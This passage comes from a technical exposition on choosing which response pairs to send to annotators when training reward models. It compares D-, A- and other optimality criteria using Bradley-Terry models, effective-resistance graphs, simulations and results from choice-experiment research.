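A developer may want to estimate the parameters themselves, for example to learn how much weight annotators place on accuracy and on politeness. A-optimality suits this aim if the features have comparable units, since it measures the average variance of the parameter estimates. D-optimality is safer if the units are arbitrary. When only some parameters matter, both criteria have versions that ignore the precision of the rest, so a developer can include a term for the order of the responses on the screen without using labels to estimate it precisely.

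Shen and colleagues choose D-optimality for neural reward models because A-optimality requires inverting the information matrix and G-optimality requires a list of responses to predict. The computational advantage over A-optimality is smaller than this suggests, because the derivative of $\log\det M$ contains the same inverse. D-optimality's invariance to linear reparameterization is a stronger argument for it. But D-optimality has a serious weakness in models with thousands of features. It maximizes the sum of the $\log\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$, so halving the variance in a direction along which responses hardly differ counts as much as halving it in the direction that separates most good responses from bad ones. A-optimality on the raw weights does not fix this, because it minimizes the sum of the variances, and the directions with little variation have the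 largest variances.

If the reward model will be used to score new responses, the I-criterion is a direct fit. It averages $xx^\top$ over the pairs the model will have to judge, which gives little weight to directions in which those pairs barely differ. G-optimality instead limits the worst prediction error, which is appropriate if a single bad error would do serious harm, but one unusual pair in the pool can then determine much of the design. Both criteria require the developer to specify which pairs matter, and a design optimized for the wrong population of pairs may be worse than a D-optimal one.

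A ranking depends on the signs of the reward differences. Two items whose rewards differ by $\Delta$ are ranked in the wrong order with probability about $\Phi(-\Delta/\text{s.e.})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and s.e. is the standard error of the difference. If A is ahead of B by 0.3 in the three-item example, the gap is small enough to leave the earlier variances almost unchanged. With 300 labels, uniform pairing then reverses A and B about 3% of the time, and the star design reverses them about 10% of the time. Without prior knowledge of the order, A-optimality with centred rewards is a reasonable choice because it weights every pair equally. Once some gaps are known to be wide, a weighted A-criterion can concentrate on the close pairs. If annotators judge longer lists instead of pairs, the design becomes a probability distribution over lists. Lalitha, Kalantari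 and colleagues work out this extension for both ratings and rankings.

Developers with two aims can combine criteria. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) distinguishes a constrained design, which maximises one efficiency while keeping another above a required level, from a compound design, which maximises a weighted combination of the two. Under the usual conditions, varying the weight in the compound criterion recovers the efficient constrained designs. A compromise can lose little efficiency. With three equal items, shares of 38%, 38% and 24% have an efficiency of at least 0.98 on the D-criterion and both versions of the A-criterion.

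## Allocating comparisons among a fixed set of items

Suppose a developer wants to estimate one reward for each of $m$ separate items, such as twelve models. Assume for now that the rewards are already known; a later section drops this assumption. Each pair then has a fixed outcome variance $v_{ij} = p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, and the developer chooses only the share of labels $w_{ij}$ that each pair gets. Although the rewards are what the experiment is meant to estimate, solving this case shows when uniform random pairing is close to the best design and when it wastes labels.

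### Spanning trees and effective resistance

Write $\bar M$ for the information matrix with one item's reward fixed at zero. By Kirchhoff's theorem, its determinant is a sum over the spanning trees $T$ of the comparison graph:

$$\det \bar M = \sum_{T}\ \prod_{ij \in T} w_{ij}\,v_{ij}.$$

With three items there are three trees, each made of two edges, so

$$\det \bar M = w_{12}v_{12}\,w_{13}v_{13} + w_{12}v_{12}\,w_{23}v_{23} + w_{13}v_{13}\,w_{23}v_{23}.$$

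Ten items have 100 million trees, so this formula is impractical for computing the determinant, but it helps in reasoning about designs. Let $\tau_{ij}$ be the fraction of the determinant that comes from trees containing the pair $ij$. The derivative of $\log\det \bar M$ with respect to $w_{ij}$ is $\tau_{ij}/w_{ij}$. In a D-optimal design this derivative is the same for every pair that gets labels, since otherwise moving labels between pairs would increase the determinant. Every tree has $m-1$ edges, so the fractions $\tau_{ij}$ add up to $m-1$, and therefore $w_{ij} = \tau_{ij}/(m-1)$. No fraction exceeds one, so no pair in a D-optimal design gets more than $1/(m-1)$ of the labels, or about 9% when comparing twelve models.

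A-optimality has a similar interpretation in terms of electrical circuits. Each edge of the comparison graph acts as a wire with resistance $1/(w_{ij}v_{ij})$. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is the resistance of the whole network between items $i$ and $j$, and it equals $n$ times the variance of their estimated reward difference. Resistances along a route add, and parallel routes combine by adding their reciprocals. In the earlier example with rewards 2.2, 0 and 0, uniform pairing gives the direct wire from A to C a resistance of 33.3 and the route through B $33.3 + 12 = 45.3$. Combined in parallel, they give 19.2, the same value as the matrix inverse.

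With centred rewards, the A-criterion is the trace of the pseudoinverse $M^+$, which plays the role of the inverse for a Laplacian. Since $R_{ij} = M^+_{ii} + M^+_{jj} - 2M^+_{ij}$ and the rows of $M^+$ sum to zero, adding up over all pairs gives

$$\operatorname{tr} M^{+} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j} R_{ij}.$$

An A-optimal design for centred rewards therefore minimises the total effective resistance of the network.

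Resistance also simplifies the equivalence theorem. Write $g_{ij} = 1/v_{ij}$ for the variance that a single label on a pair would give to its reward difference. It is 4 for an even pair, 11.1 for a 90-to-10 pair and 101 for a 99-to-1 pair. As Röttger and colleagues show, a design is D-optimal exactly when

$$R_{ij} \le (m-1)\,g_{ij} \quad \text{for every pair},$$

with equality for the pairs that get labels. A pair can be left out if the rest of the network already estimates its reward difference precisely enough.

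### Equal rewards

If all rewards are equal, every pair has an outcome variance of 0.25 and uniform pairing is optimal. Relabelling the items in any design leaves the determinant unchanged, because all items have the same reward. Averaging the design over all relabellings gives every pair the same share of comparisons. Since $\log\det \bar M$ is concave in the shares, the averaged design is at least as good as the original. The same argument covers A-optimality with centred rewards, because the total resistance is convex in the shares.

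Every estimated reward difference then has variance $4(m-1)/n$. With twelve models and 1,000 labels, the standard error of each difference is 0.21. No other design does better on either criterion, so a design can improve on uniform pairing among separate items only when their rewards differ.

### Three items

Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*, solved the three-item problem exactly. If all three pairs get labels, the optimality condition requires $R_{ij} = 2g_{ij}$ for each of them, and solving these equations gives

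$$w_{12} = \frac{g_{12}\,(g_{13}+g_{23}-g_{12})}{2(g_{12}g_{13}+g_{12}g_{23}+g_{13}g_{23}) - g_{12}^2-g_{13}^2-g_{23}^2},$$

with the other two shares following by relabelling. For rewards of 2.2, 0 and 0, the best design gives 45% of the labels to the even pair and 27.5% to each of the lopsided ones. Uniform pairing has a D-efficiency of 0.98 here, so one item that wins 90% of its comparisons is hardly a reason to abandon it.

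The formula gives a positive share to a pair only if its $g$ is smaller than the sum of the other two. Otherwise the optimal design omits the pair and splits the labels equally between the remaining two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of $\Delta$ gives $g = 2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$. Because this grows exponentially, the $g$ of the outer pair exceeds the sum for the two neighbouring pairs once the gaps are wide enough. If the three rewards are evenly spaced, this happens when the gap between neighbours reaches 1.06. At that point each item beats the next one down 74% of the time and the top item beats the bottom one 89% of the time, so a pair can stop being worth labelling well before its outcome is certain.

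Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 are well past this threshold. Each neighbouring pair has an outcome variance of 0.105, so $g$ is 9.5. The outer pair has an outcome variance of 0.0177, so $g$ is 56.6, far more than $9.5 + 9.5$. The D-optimal design gives half of the labels to each neighbouring pair, and its determinant is $\tfrac14 \times 0.105^2 = 0.00276$. Under uniform pairing the determinant is

$$\tfrac19\left(0.105^2 + 2 \times 0.105 \times 0.0177\right) = 0.00164.$$

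The D-efficiency of uniform pairing is the square root of the ratio, or 0.77, so it needs 30% more labels.

| Design for rewards 4, 2 and 0 | D-efficiency | A-efficiency, centred rewards | Standard error of 4 minus 2 | Standard error of 2 minus 0 | Standard error of 4 minus 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs only | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Uniform random pairing | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
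| Top item against each of the others | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The standard errors assume 300 labels. Comparing only neighbours gives a better estimate of the difference between the top and bottom items than uniform pairing does, although no annotator compares those two. Using the top item as a fixed benchmark, a common way to evaluate models, is much worse than either design because half of the labels go to a pair whose result is almost certain.

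### Longer lists and the path theorem

Kahle and colleagues prove in *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (a retitled version of their 2019 paper) that if a D-optimal design for $m$ items uses only $m-1$ pairs, the fewest that can connect them, its comparison graph is a path. With four or more items, a star or any other branching tree is therefore never D-optimal, whatever their rewards.

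This follows from the optimality condition. A connected design with $m-1$ pairs is a tree, so its determinant is a single product, which is largest when each pair gets a share of $1/(m-1)$. The effective resistance between two items is then $m-1$ times the sum of the $g$ values along the route between them. The design is optimal only if each omitted pair has a $g$ at least as large as that sum. Suppose an item has two comparison partners that both rank above it. The reward difference between the partners is smaller than the difference between the item and the higher partner. The $g$ of the omitted pair formed by the partners is therefore smaller than one of the two terms in the sum, and the condition fails. It fails for the same reason if both partners rank below the item. Each item can thus have at most one partner above it and one below it, so the tree is a path through the items in order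 of reward.

The condition also shows when this path is optimal. For three consecutive items with gaps $a$ and $b$, the outer pair can be left out if

$$1 + \cosh a + \cosh b \le \cosh(a+b), \qquad \cosh z = \tfrac12(e^z + e^{-z}).$$

The right-hand side grows faster than the left as either gap widens, so if this condition holds for every three consecutive items, it also holds for pairs further apart. In particular, the path is D-optimal for any number of items if every gap is at least 1.06.

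When rewards are unequal but not widely separated, the optimal design can omit some pairs. For four items, Kahle and colleagues derive explicit polynomial inequalities that divide the possible rewards into regions, one for each optimal comparison graph. They follow the optimal design along a line through these regions, on which the rewards move apart at unequal rates. The design starts with all six pairs and shrinks to five when the first item's reward relative to the fourth reaches about 1.4, to four at about 2.1, and to three at about 2.9. Uniform pairing eventually needs twice as many labels as the optimal design.

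These algebraic methods did not finish in a reasonable time for five items. Röttger and colleagues later solved cases with five items using the resistance form of the problem. They prove that the optimal shares are ratios of polynomials in the strengths $e^{r_i}$ if the comparison graph is chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more items has an edge between two items that are not adjacent in the loop. In their simulations, every D-optimal design had a chordal graph, and they conjecture that this always holds.

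### The limit for widely spaced rewards

The factor of two for four items is an instance of a general limit. Let the $m$ rewards be evenly spaced with a gap of $\Delta$, and let $\Delta$ grow. For a large gap, the outcome variance of a pair is close to $e^{-|r_i - r_j|}$, so a tree's contribution to the determinant shrinks exponentially with the total length of its edges. The path through neighbouring items has a total length of $(m-1)\Delta$, and every other tree is longer by at least $\Delta$. As $\Delta$ grows, the contributions of the other trees vanish relative to that of the path. Both determinants then contain the same product of outcome variances, which cancels from their ratio and leaves only the shares. Uniform pairing gives each neighbouring pair a share of $2/(m(m-1))$, and the optimal design gives it $1/(m-1)$, so

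$$\text{D-efficiency of uniform pairing} \to \left[\left(\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\right)^{m-1} \Big/ \left(\frac{1}{m-1}\right)^{m-1}\right]^{1/(m-1)} = \frac{2}{m}.$$

Only $m-1$ of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs are useful in this limit, and uniform pairing allocates a fraction $2/m$ of its labels to them. The limiting efficiency is 0.67 for three items, 0.5 for four and 0.2 for ten. With a gap of 2, the efficiencies are still somewhat higher, at 0.77, 0.61 and about 0.27.

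The ten-item limit matches the 80% saving claimed in the Stanford slides, but it depends on extreme conditions. With a gap of 2 between neighbours, ten items span a reward difference of 18, so the odds are 65 million to one that the top item beats the bottom one. At a gap of 5, where the efficiency is closer to the limit, the weaker of two neighbours wins only one comparison in 150. The optimal design also requires the developer to know the complete ranking in advance, which would leave little reason to buy labels except to measure the gaps.

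A more realistic list has many items within a limited range of rewards, so each item has several close competitors. Uniform pairing then uses a larger share of its labels on informative pairs, so its efficiency depends on how far apart the rewards are relative to the number of items.

### Where D- and A-optimality differ on a path

Once the comparison graph is a path, the two criteria distribute labels differently. Suppose that four items form the path 1-2-3-4 and that the three neighbouring pairs have equal outcome variances. The D-optimal shares are one third each. For the A-criterion with centred rewards, count how many of the six pairs of items have a route that crosses each edge. The outer edges lie on three routes each, and the middle edge lies on four. The total effective resistance is therefore proportional to

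$$\frac{3}{w_{12}} + \frac{4}{w_{23}} + \frac{3}{w_{34}}.$$

The A-optimal shares are proportional to $\sqrt3$, $2$ and $\sqrt3$, or about 0.317, 0.366 and 0.317. The middle pair gets more labels because an error there affects more of the estimated differences. Equal shares are nearly as good, with an A-efficiency of 0.995.

The D-optimal and A-optimal designs differ more when outcome variances are unequal. With three items and gaps of 2 and 4, the D-optimal design again splits the labels equally between the neighbouring pairs, because multiplying a pair's outcome variance by a constant multiplies the determinant of every design on the path by the same constant. The A-optimal shares are inversely proportional to the square root of each pair's outcome variance, which gives 29% of the labels to the pair with the smaller gap and 71% to the pair with the larger one. An A-optimal design avoids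 a lopsided pair if comparisons through other items give the same precision with fewer labels, but it gives extra labels to a lopsided pair that is the only link between two parts of the list.

### Simulated rewards and two real datasets

Röttger and colleagues measured how quickly uniform allocation loses efficiency when rewards come from a normal distribution. They used six items and asked for the best of three, so the candidates were 20 sets of three rather than 15 pairs. For each of four standard deviations, they drew 1,000 reward vectors, computed the D-optimal design and compared it with an equal split over all 20 sets.

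| Standard deviation of the rewards | Average D-efficiency of the equal split | Average number of sets in the D-optimal design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0.893 | 11.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.683 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 5.9 |

At a standard deviation of 1, the optimal design leaves out almost half of the sets, yet the equal split wastes only about 11% of its labels. At a standard deviation of 2, the equal split wastes nearly half. The exact figures do not apply to pairs, because a set of three can contain two closely matched items even when the third is far behind, but the pairwise results for three and four items show the same pattern.

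The same paper tests two balanced designs, each using ten of the 20 sets. Both are optimal when all rewards are equal. As the rewards move apart along a line, one becomes more efficient than the equal split and the other less efficient, so a developer needs more than balance to decide which sets to drop.

Only one of the paper's two real datasets consists of pairs. It contains 633 matches between 13 cricket teams in the Indian Premier League from 2008 to 2017. Röttger and colleagues treated the estimated strengths as the true ones and computed the optimal design for them. An equal number of matches for all 78 pairs of teams would have a D-efficiency of 0.988, compared with 0.775 for the actual schedule, so switching to an equal split would save about 22% of the matches. Optimising the schedule further would save only about 1%, because most pairs are already informative when the strongest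 team beats the weakest about 80% of the time, as it does under these estimates. The league did not arrange its matches to estimate team strengths, but the example shows that an unplanned set of comparisons can be much less efficient than uniform pairing.

In the other dataset, 124 people in Norfolk each saw four out of six images of climate change, such as flooding in London or the extinction of polar bears, and chose the most concerning. The study used nine of the 15 possible sets of four and had a D-efficiency of 0.954. An equal split over all 15 sets would have achieved 0.966. Röttger and colleagues rounded the optimal design to whole numbers of participants, which left its efficiency at 0.99997.

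### Graphs that work for every reward vector

A developer who does not know the rewards can choose the comparison graph with the smallest worst-case error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied this minimax problem in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume that every centred reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, split the labels equally over the edges of a graph, and analyse the squared error, summed over items, for the worst rewards in that range. Without the bound $B$, outcomes could be arbitrarily close to certain and the worst-case error would be infinite.

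The best possible error grows in proportion to $m^2/n$. A graph achieves this rate if the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian is of order $1/m$ when the edge weights sum to one. This eigenvalue is small when a graph has a bottleneck, meaning that few labels connect one large group of items with the rest. Four kinds of graph achieve the best rate:

- the complete graph, in which every pair is compared
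- the star
- the complete bipartite graph, in which the items form two groups of similar size and every comparison crosses between them
- the expander, a sparse graph in which each item has only a few partners but no large group is poorly connected to the rest

The worst-case error grows at least as fast as $m^3/n$ for the path, the cycle and the barbell (two fully compared groups joined by a single pair). Shah and colleagues could not determine whether a two-dimensional grid achieves the best rate.

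The path is D-optimal for widely spaced rewards but performs poorly here because the rewards are too close together. Twelve evenly spaced items need a total spread of almost 12, or odds of more than 100,000 to one between the top and the bottom, before the path becomes D-optimal. If the range is fixed and the number of items grows, neighbouring rewards move closer together and a path accumulates error at every step for no benefit. With equal rewards, the centred A-criterion is $(m+1)/3$ times as large for the path as for uniform pairing, so with 100 items the path needs about 34 times as many labels to match uniform pairing on this criterion. For the star the factor is $2(m-1)/m$, or just under two. The D-criterion is the same for all trees when rewards are equal, so both graphs have a D-efficiency of 0.52 with 100 items.

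Shah and colleagues conjecture that the minimax error is proportional to the trace of the Laplacian's pseudoinverse, divided by $n$. With equal outcome variances, this is the centred A-criterion. They prove the corresponding result only for numerical measurements of differences, where an annotator reports how much better one item is than another. Their bounds for preference labels do not determine the constant factors, which can be large when $B$ is large. The bounds therefore show that the star and the complete graph scale in the same way, but not that the star needs nearly twice as many labels.

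Simulations in the paper agree with the predicted ranking. They use the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution function, and average the error over 40 trials for each setting. The complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, and the path and the barbell had the highest. The ranking held when the true rewards followed the proof's worst-case construction for the complete graph or the star.

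A developer who checks predictions only on the pairs that the design compared may not notice that the graph is poor. Shah and colleagues weight the squared error in each reward difference by how often the design compares that pair, and the best achievable error is then proportional to $m/n$ for every connected graph. A barbell therefore does as well as a complete graph on this measure, up to constant factors, even though it gives a poor estimate of the difference between its two halves. Testing a fitted model on a uniform sample of all pairs would reveal the problem.

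For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander graph rather than the complete graph. Comparing every pair of 1,000 items once takes 499,500 labels, while an expander that pairs each item with ten others takes only 5,000, and its estimation error shrinks at the same rate.

Sparse designs depend on the Bradley-Terry model, or a similar formula, to infer the results of comparisons that nobody made. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) drops the formula and assumes only that win probabilities are consistent with a common ranking. Under this weaker assumption, a connected graph is no longer sufficient. If the graph contains a large group of items that are never compared with each other, the estimates can remain wrong however many labels the developer collects. In a star graph, all the items except the central one form such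 a group.

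## Choosing pairs when the reward depends on features

When items have separate rewards, a label helps estimate a third item's reward only through the comparison graph. With shared feature weights, a training step on a label with feature difference $x$ directly changes the estimated reward of any other response $c$ in proportion to $x^\top\phi(c)$, even if no annotator has read $c$.

Pairs now differ in the length and direction of $x$ as well as in outcome variance. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006) point out in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* that the information matrix differs from that of ordinary linear regression only by the factor $p(1-p)$. In linear regression, an experimenter would make the differences as large as possible. With preference labels, large differences also reduce the outcome variance, which limits how large they should be. This limit can be calculated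 exactly for one feature.

### The best pair for a single feature

With one feature of weight $\theta$, a label carries information $x^2p(1-p)$ about that weight. Let $u = \theta x$ be the reward difference. The information equals $u^2p(1-p)/\theta^2$, so the best pair maximises $u^2p(1-p)$. The logarithm of $p(1-p)$ has derivative $1-2p$ with respect to $u$, and setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

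$$\frac{2}{u} = 2p - 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u\tanh\frac{u}{2} = 2 .$$

The positive solution is $u \approx 2.40$, which gives $p \approx 0.92$. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues derived the same value for surveys in which travellers choose between, say, a cheaper journey and a faster one.

| Reward difference $u$ | Win probability | Outcome variance | $u^2p(1-p)$ | Labels needed to match one label at $u = 2.40$ |
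|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.0025 | 176 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 2.2 |
| 2.40 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.089 | 4.9 |

The most informative pair is therefore one in which one item is strongly favored, but any pair with a reward difference between about 1.8 and 3.1 provides at least 90% of the maximum information. If no pair in the pool has a reward difference as large as 2.4, the best pair is the one with the largest feature difference.

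The maximum of 0.439 also limits how precisely any design can estimate a weight, however many features the model has. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the variance of the estimate $\hat\theta_j$ satisfies

$$\frac{(M^{-1})_{jj}}{n} \;\ge\; \frac{\theta_j^2}{n\,\theta^\top M\theta} \;\ge\; \frac{\theta_j^2}{0.439\,n},$$

because $\theta^\top M\theta$ is the weighted average of $u^2p(1-p)$ over the labelled pairs. With 100 labels, the standard error of every weight is therefore at least 15% of the weight itself. Toner and colleagues state this limit without a formal proof.

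### Rules that use only one of the two factors

A popular rule in machine learning, which Shen and colleagues call entropy sampling, is to label the most uncertain pairs, those whose predicted probability under the current model is closest to 0.5. With a single feature, this is nearly the worst rule because it favors pairs of nearly identical responses, whose labels provide almost no information. The rule is sensible only among pairs whose feature differences have similar lengths and directions.

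The opposite rule, which Shen and colleagues call maximum difference, picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. This makes some sense for finding good responses, but it is also poor for estimating weights. A developer needs about 20 labels at a reward difference of 8 to get as much information about the weights as one label gives at a difference of 2.4.

One can also ignore the outcome variance and choose pairs by their feature differences alone. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, do this by maximising the determinant of a sum of $xx^\top$ terms, which amounts to approximating the logistic regression by a linear one. This requires no knowledge of the rewards, and it loses very little when all reward differences are small, because the outcome variance is then close to 0.25 for every pair. But at a reward difference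 of 4, the approximation overstates the information in a label by a factor of 14, so the rule favours pairs whose winner is almost certain.

### Why several features change the answer

With one feature, an even pair must have a feature difference of zero. With two or more, differences can offset each other. Suppose annotators care about accuracy and politeness, each of which is either present or absent and has a weight of 2. An accurate but rude response and a polite but inaccurate one then have equal rewards, even though they differ in both features.

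Four kinds of pair are available. The D-optimal shares of the labels are as follows:

| Pair | Reward difference | Win probability | Outcome variance | D-optimal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and rude against inaccurate and polite | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Responses that differ only in accuracy | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 28% |
| Responses that differ only in politeness | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 28% |
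| Accurate and polite against inaccurate and rude | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0% |

The even pair shows how annotators trade accuracy against politeness, so it measures the difference between the two weights. Only the uneven pairs can measure their sum, so a design that uses the even pair alone has a determinant of zero. A design that uses only the pairs with a single differing feature has a D-efficiency of 0.61. Uniform random pairing of the four possible responses, which includes all these pairs, has a D-efficiency of 0.81.

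The number of features also affects how uneven the best pairs are. Suppose that $d-1$ features always differ by a fixed amount and that the designer can vary one more feature freely to set the reward difference at $u$ or $-u$. If the signs of the differences are balanced, the determinant is proportional to

$$u^2\,[p(1-p)]^d .$$

The outcome variance multiplies the whole matrix, so the determinant contains it as a factor $d$ times but contains the benefit of a larger $u$ only once. The best reward difference then solves $u\tanh(u/2) = 2/d$. It is 2.40 for one feature (a win probability of 0.92), 1.54 for two (0.82), 1.22 for three (0.77), 0.64 for ten (0.66) and 0.20 for a hundred (0.55). The review *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives the two-feature value as the D-optimal setting for a logistic regression with an intercept and one variable, where the intercept corresponds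 to the feature that always differs.

Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, obtains designs of this form for choices among several options. They resemble standard designs, except that one attribute is adjusted to control the choice probabilities. In a consumer survey, that attribute might be price. A developer choosing among existing responses cannot adjust an attribute this way, but can search a large pool for pairs whose large feature differences nearly cancel in the reward.

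### Utility balance in choice experiments

Market researchers faced this problem long before language models were trained on preferences. They ask people to choose between hypothetical products, then estimate how much weight people give each attribute. They traditionally designed these choices by assuming that every weight was zero. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that reasonable guesses at the weights lead to more efficient designs, because the designer can use them to make the options more nearly equal in utility, the economists' word for reward.

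Exchanging the levels of one attribute between the two options can improve the balance. This flips the sign of one entry in $x$ without changing the length of $x$, so it can raise the outcome variance without making the feature difference smaller. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) reports that swapping and relabelling levels improved the efficiency of one of Huber and Zwerina's designs by 33% and raised the number of balanced pairs from 0 to 11 out of 15.

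Balancing all 15 would have been a mistake. If every pair is even, then $x_k^\top\theta = 0$ for each pair, and

$$M\theta = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)\,x_k\,(x_k^\top\theta) = 0 ,$$

so the matrix has no inverse. Hauser and Toubia make this argument for ratings on a numerical scale, and it applies equally to choices. The labels would be coin tosses, equally probable under $\theta$, $2\theta$ and $-\theta$. They could reveal that accuracy and politeness have equal weight, but not whether annotators like or dislike the two.

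Balance helps because of the factor $p(1-p)$. That factor disappears if respondents give a numerical rating of how much better one option is and their errors have the same variance for every pair, so balance no longer helps. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, a widely used program that selected balanced pairs for numerical ratings was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design with uncorrelated attributes. For binary choices, Hauser and Toubia prove that the A-optimal questions become more balanced as respondents become more accurate. Greater accuracy corresponds to larger weights, which make choices more lopsided for a given feature difference.

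Toner and colleagues appear to contradict the case for balance by arguing for choice probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, whereas the usual advice in transport research was to offer travellers "difficult" choices. They report that a design based on this rule outperformed a standard one in a study of motorists' parking choices. But the rule minimises the variance of an individual weight, and it assumes the designer can set costs and travel times freely. A researcher who only wants to know how much money people would pay to save a minute needs the ratio of two weights. Evenly balanced pairs with large opposing differences are the most useful for estimating that ratio, and Toner and colleagues acknowledge that its variance can be made arbitrarily small if the differences can grow without bound.

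Multiplying all of a reward model's weights by a positive constant changes its predicted probabilities but not its ranking of responses. Evenly matched pairs whose features differ greatly are therefore valuable for ranking, provided that the design also includes enough uneven pairs to establish which direction increases the reward. If the predicted probabilities must also be accurate, the design needs more pairs with a clear favourite.

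### Random pairing and rare features

Suppose a developer draws two responses independently from the same population and sends them to an annotator. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features in that population, the average of $xx^\top$ is $2\Sigma$, because the variances of two independent draws add. When the rewards are close together, every outcome variance is about 0.25, so

$$M_{\text{uniform}} \approx \tfrac14 \cdot 2\Sigma = \tfrac12\Sigma .$$

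Random pairing thus measures each feature in proportion to how much it varies. A binary feature present in a share $q$ of responses has variance $q(1-q)$, which is small when the feature is rare.

Take two independent binary features, one present in 50% of responses and the other in 5%. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.0475. Only 9.5% of random pairs differ in the rare feature, so the other 90.5% of labels say nothing about its weight. Now compare this with a design that uses only pairs that differ in both features, with half of them pitting a response that has both against one that has neither. The information matrices are

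$$M_{\text{uniform}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.125 & 0\\ 0 & 0.024\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{both}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

A single label gives at most 0.25 Fisher information about the weight of a binary feature, so no design can improve on $M_{\text{both}}$ for either weight.

| | Uniform random pairing | Pairs that differ in both features |
|---|---|---|
| D-efficiency | 0.22 | 1 |
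| A-efficiency | 0.16 | 1 |
| Standard error of the common feature's weight, 1,000 labels | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| Standard error of the rare feature's weight, 1,000 labels | 0.205 | 0.063 |

Uniform pairing needs 4.6 times as many labels to match the optimal design on the D-criterion and 6.3 times as many on the A-criterion. The saving of up to 80% claimed in the Stanford slides is therefore possible here without the extreme rewards it required for separate items. Most of the loss is in the rare feature, whose weight takes 10.5 times as many labels to estimate equally precisely.

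The designed pairs are still better under a criterion that gives little importance to the rare feature, which appears in only 5% of responses. One such criterion is the average variance of the predicted reward difference over random pairs. This average is $8/n$ for uniform pairing and $2.4/n$ for the designed pairs, so the efficiency of uniform pairing is only 0.30, even though it chooses training pairs in the same way as the test pairs.

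The design is also feasible. About 4.75% of random pairs differ in both features, which is 1,330 pairs in a pool of 28,000. With a budget of 5,000 labels, the developer would have to label each of these pairs almost four times. To avoid so many repeats, the developer could add pairs that differ only in the rare feature, which are about as common.

How close uniform pairing comes to the optimum depends on the most unusual pairs in the pool. When rewards are close together, the left-hand side of the equivalence theorem's D-condition is $\tfrac12 x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, which averages $d$ over the pool. Uniform pairing is close to D-optimal if no pair is far above that average. In the rare-feature example, pairs that differ in both features reach 12.5 against an average of 2. If a model instead had 768 normally distributed features, the largest value among 28,000 pairs would be around 930, which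 guarantees a D-efficiency of about 0.8. With many features of this kind, nearly every random pair differs by a similar amount once the features are standardised, so an optimal design can improve little on uniform pairing.

So uniform pairing is a good choice when the rewards are close together and the features have no rare or extreme values. It can still be inefficient when the features are binary and each is present in half of the responses. The two responses in a random pair agree on half of these features on average, so uniform pairing is only about 0.5 as efficient as using pairs that differ in every feature, if the developer can find such pairs.

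### Factorial designs for two-level attributes

Suppose an experimenter can construct the options instead of taking them from a pool. Each option has $K$ attributes with two levels each, and all weights are assumed to be close to zero. Nyarko (2019), in *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions*, groups the pairs by the number of attributes $h$ in which the two options differ. If a design spreads its labels evenly over all pairs with a given $h$, the information about each weight is proportional to $h/K$. The best pairs therefore differ in every attribute.

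The design does not need every such pair. With accuracy, politeness and brevity as the attributes, four comparisons are enough:

- accurate, polite and short against inaccurate, rude and long
- accurate, rude and long against inaccurate, polite and short
- inaccurate, polite and long against accurate, rude and short
- inaccurate, rude and short against accurate, polite and long

For any two attributes, one item has both favourable levels in two of the four pairs, and each item has one favourable level in the other two. With equal shares of the comparisons, the contributions to each off-diagonal entry of the information matrix therefore cancel, and the four pairs give the same matrix as all the mirror-image pairs.

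However, mirror-image pairs give no information about first-order interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. For example, politeness might matter more when the response is accurate. If we code the levels as $+1$ and $-1$, the interaction is an extra feature equal to the product of the two levels. Reversing both levels leaves the product unchanged, so this feature has a difference of zero in every mirror-image pair. In Nyarko's analysis, the information about such interactions is proportional to $h(K-h)$ when the options show all $K$ attributes, so the best pairs for estimating them differ in about half of the attributes. No single design is best for both the individual weights and the interactions, so an experimenter who wants to estimate both has to mix pairs with different values of $h$.

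Huber and Zwerina criticised the assumption of near-zero weights. In the earlier example with weights of 2, a design with only mirror-image pairs would use half of its labels on the 98-to-2 pair and have a D-efficiency of 0.78. These designs are a reasonable starting point when a developer knows nothing about the weights, but when the weights are larger, the design should include some pairs that differ in fewer features.

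Pairs that differ in many respects are also harder to judge. Researchers therefore often use partial profiles, which show only $S$ of the $K$ attributes in each comparison. This reduces the information about each weight to at most $S/K$ of what full profiles provide. If four of ten attributes appear at a time, the experimenter needs 2.5 times as many labels, unless the easier task makes the answers more reliable.

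### Pairs within and across prompts

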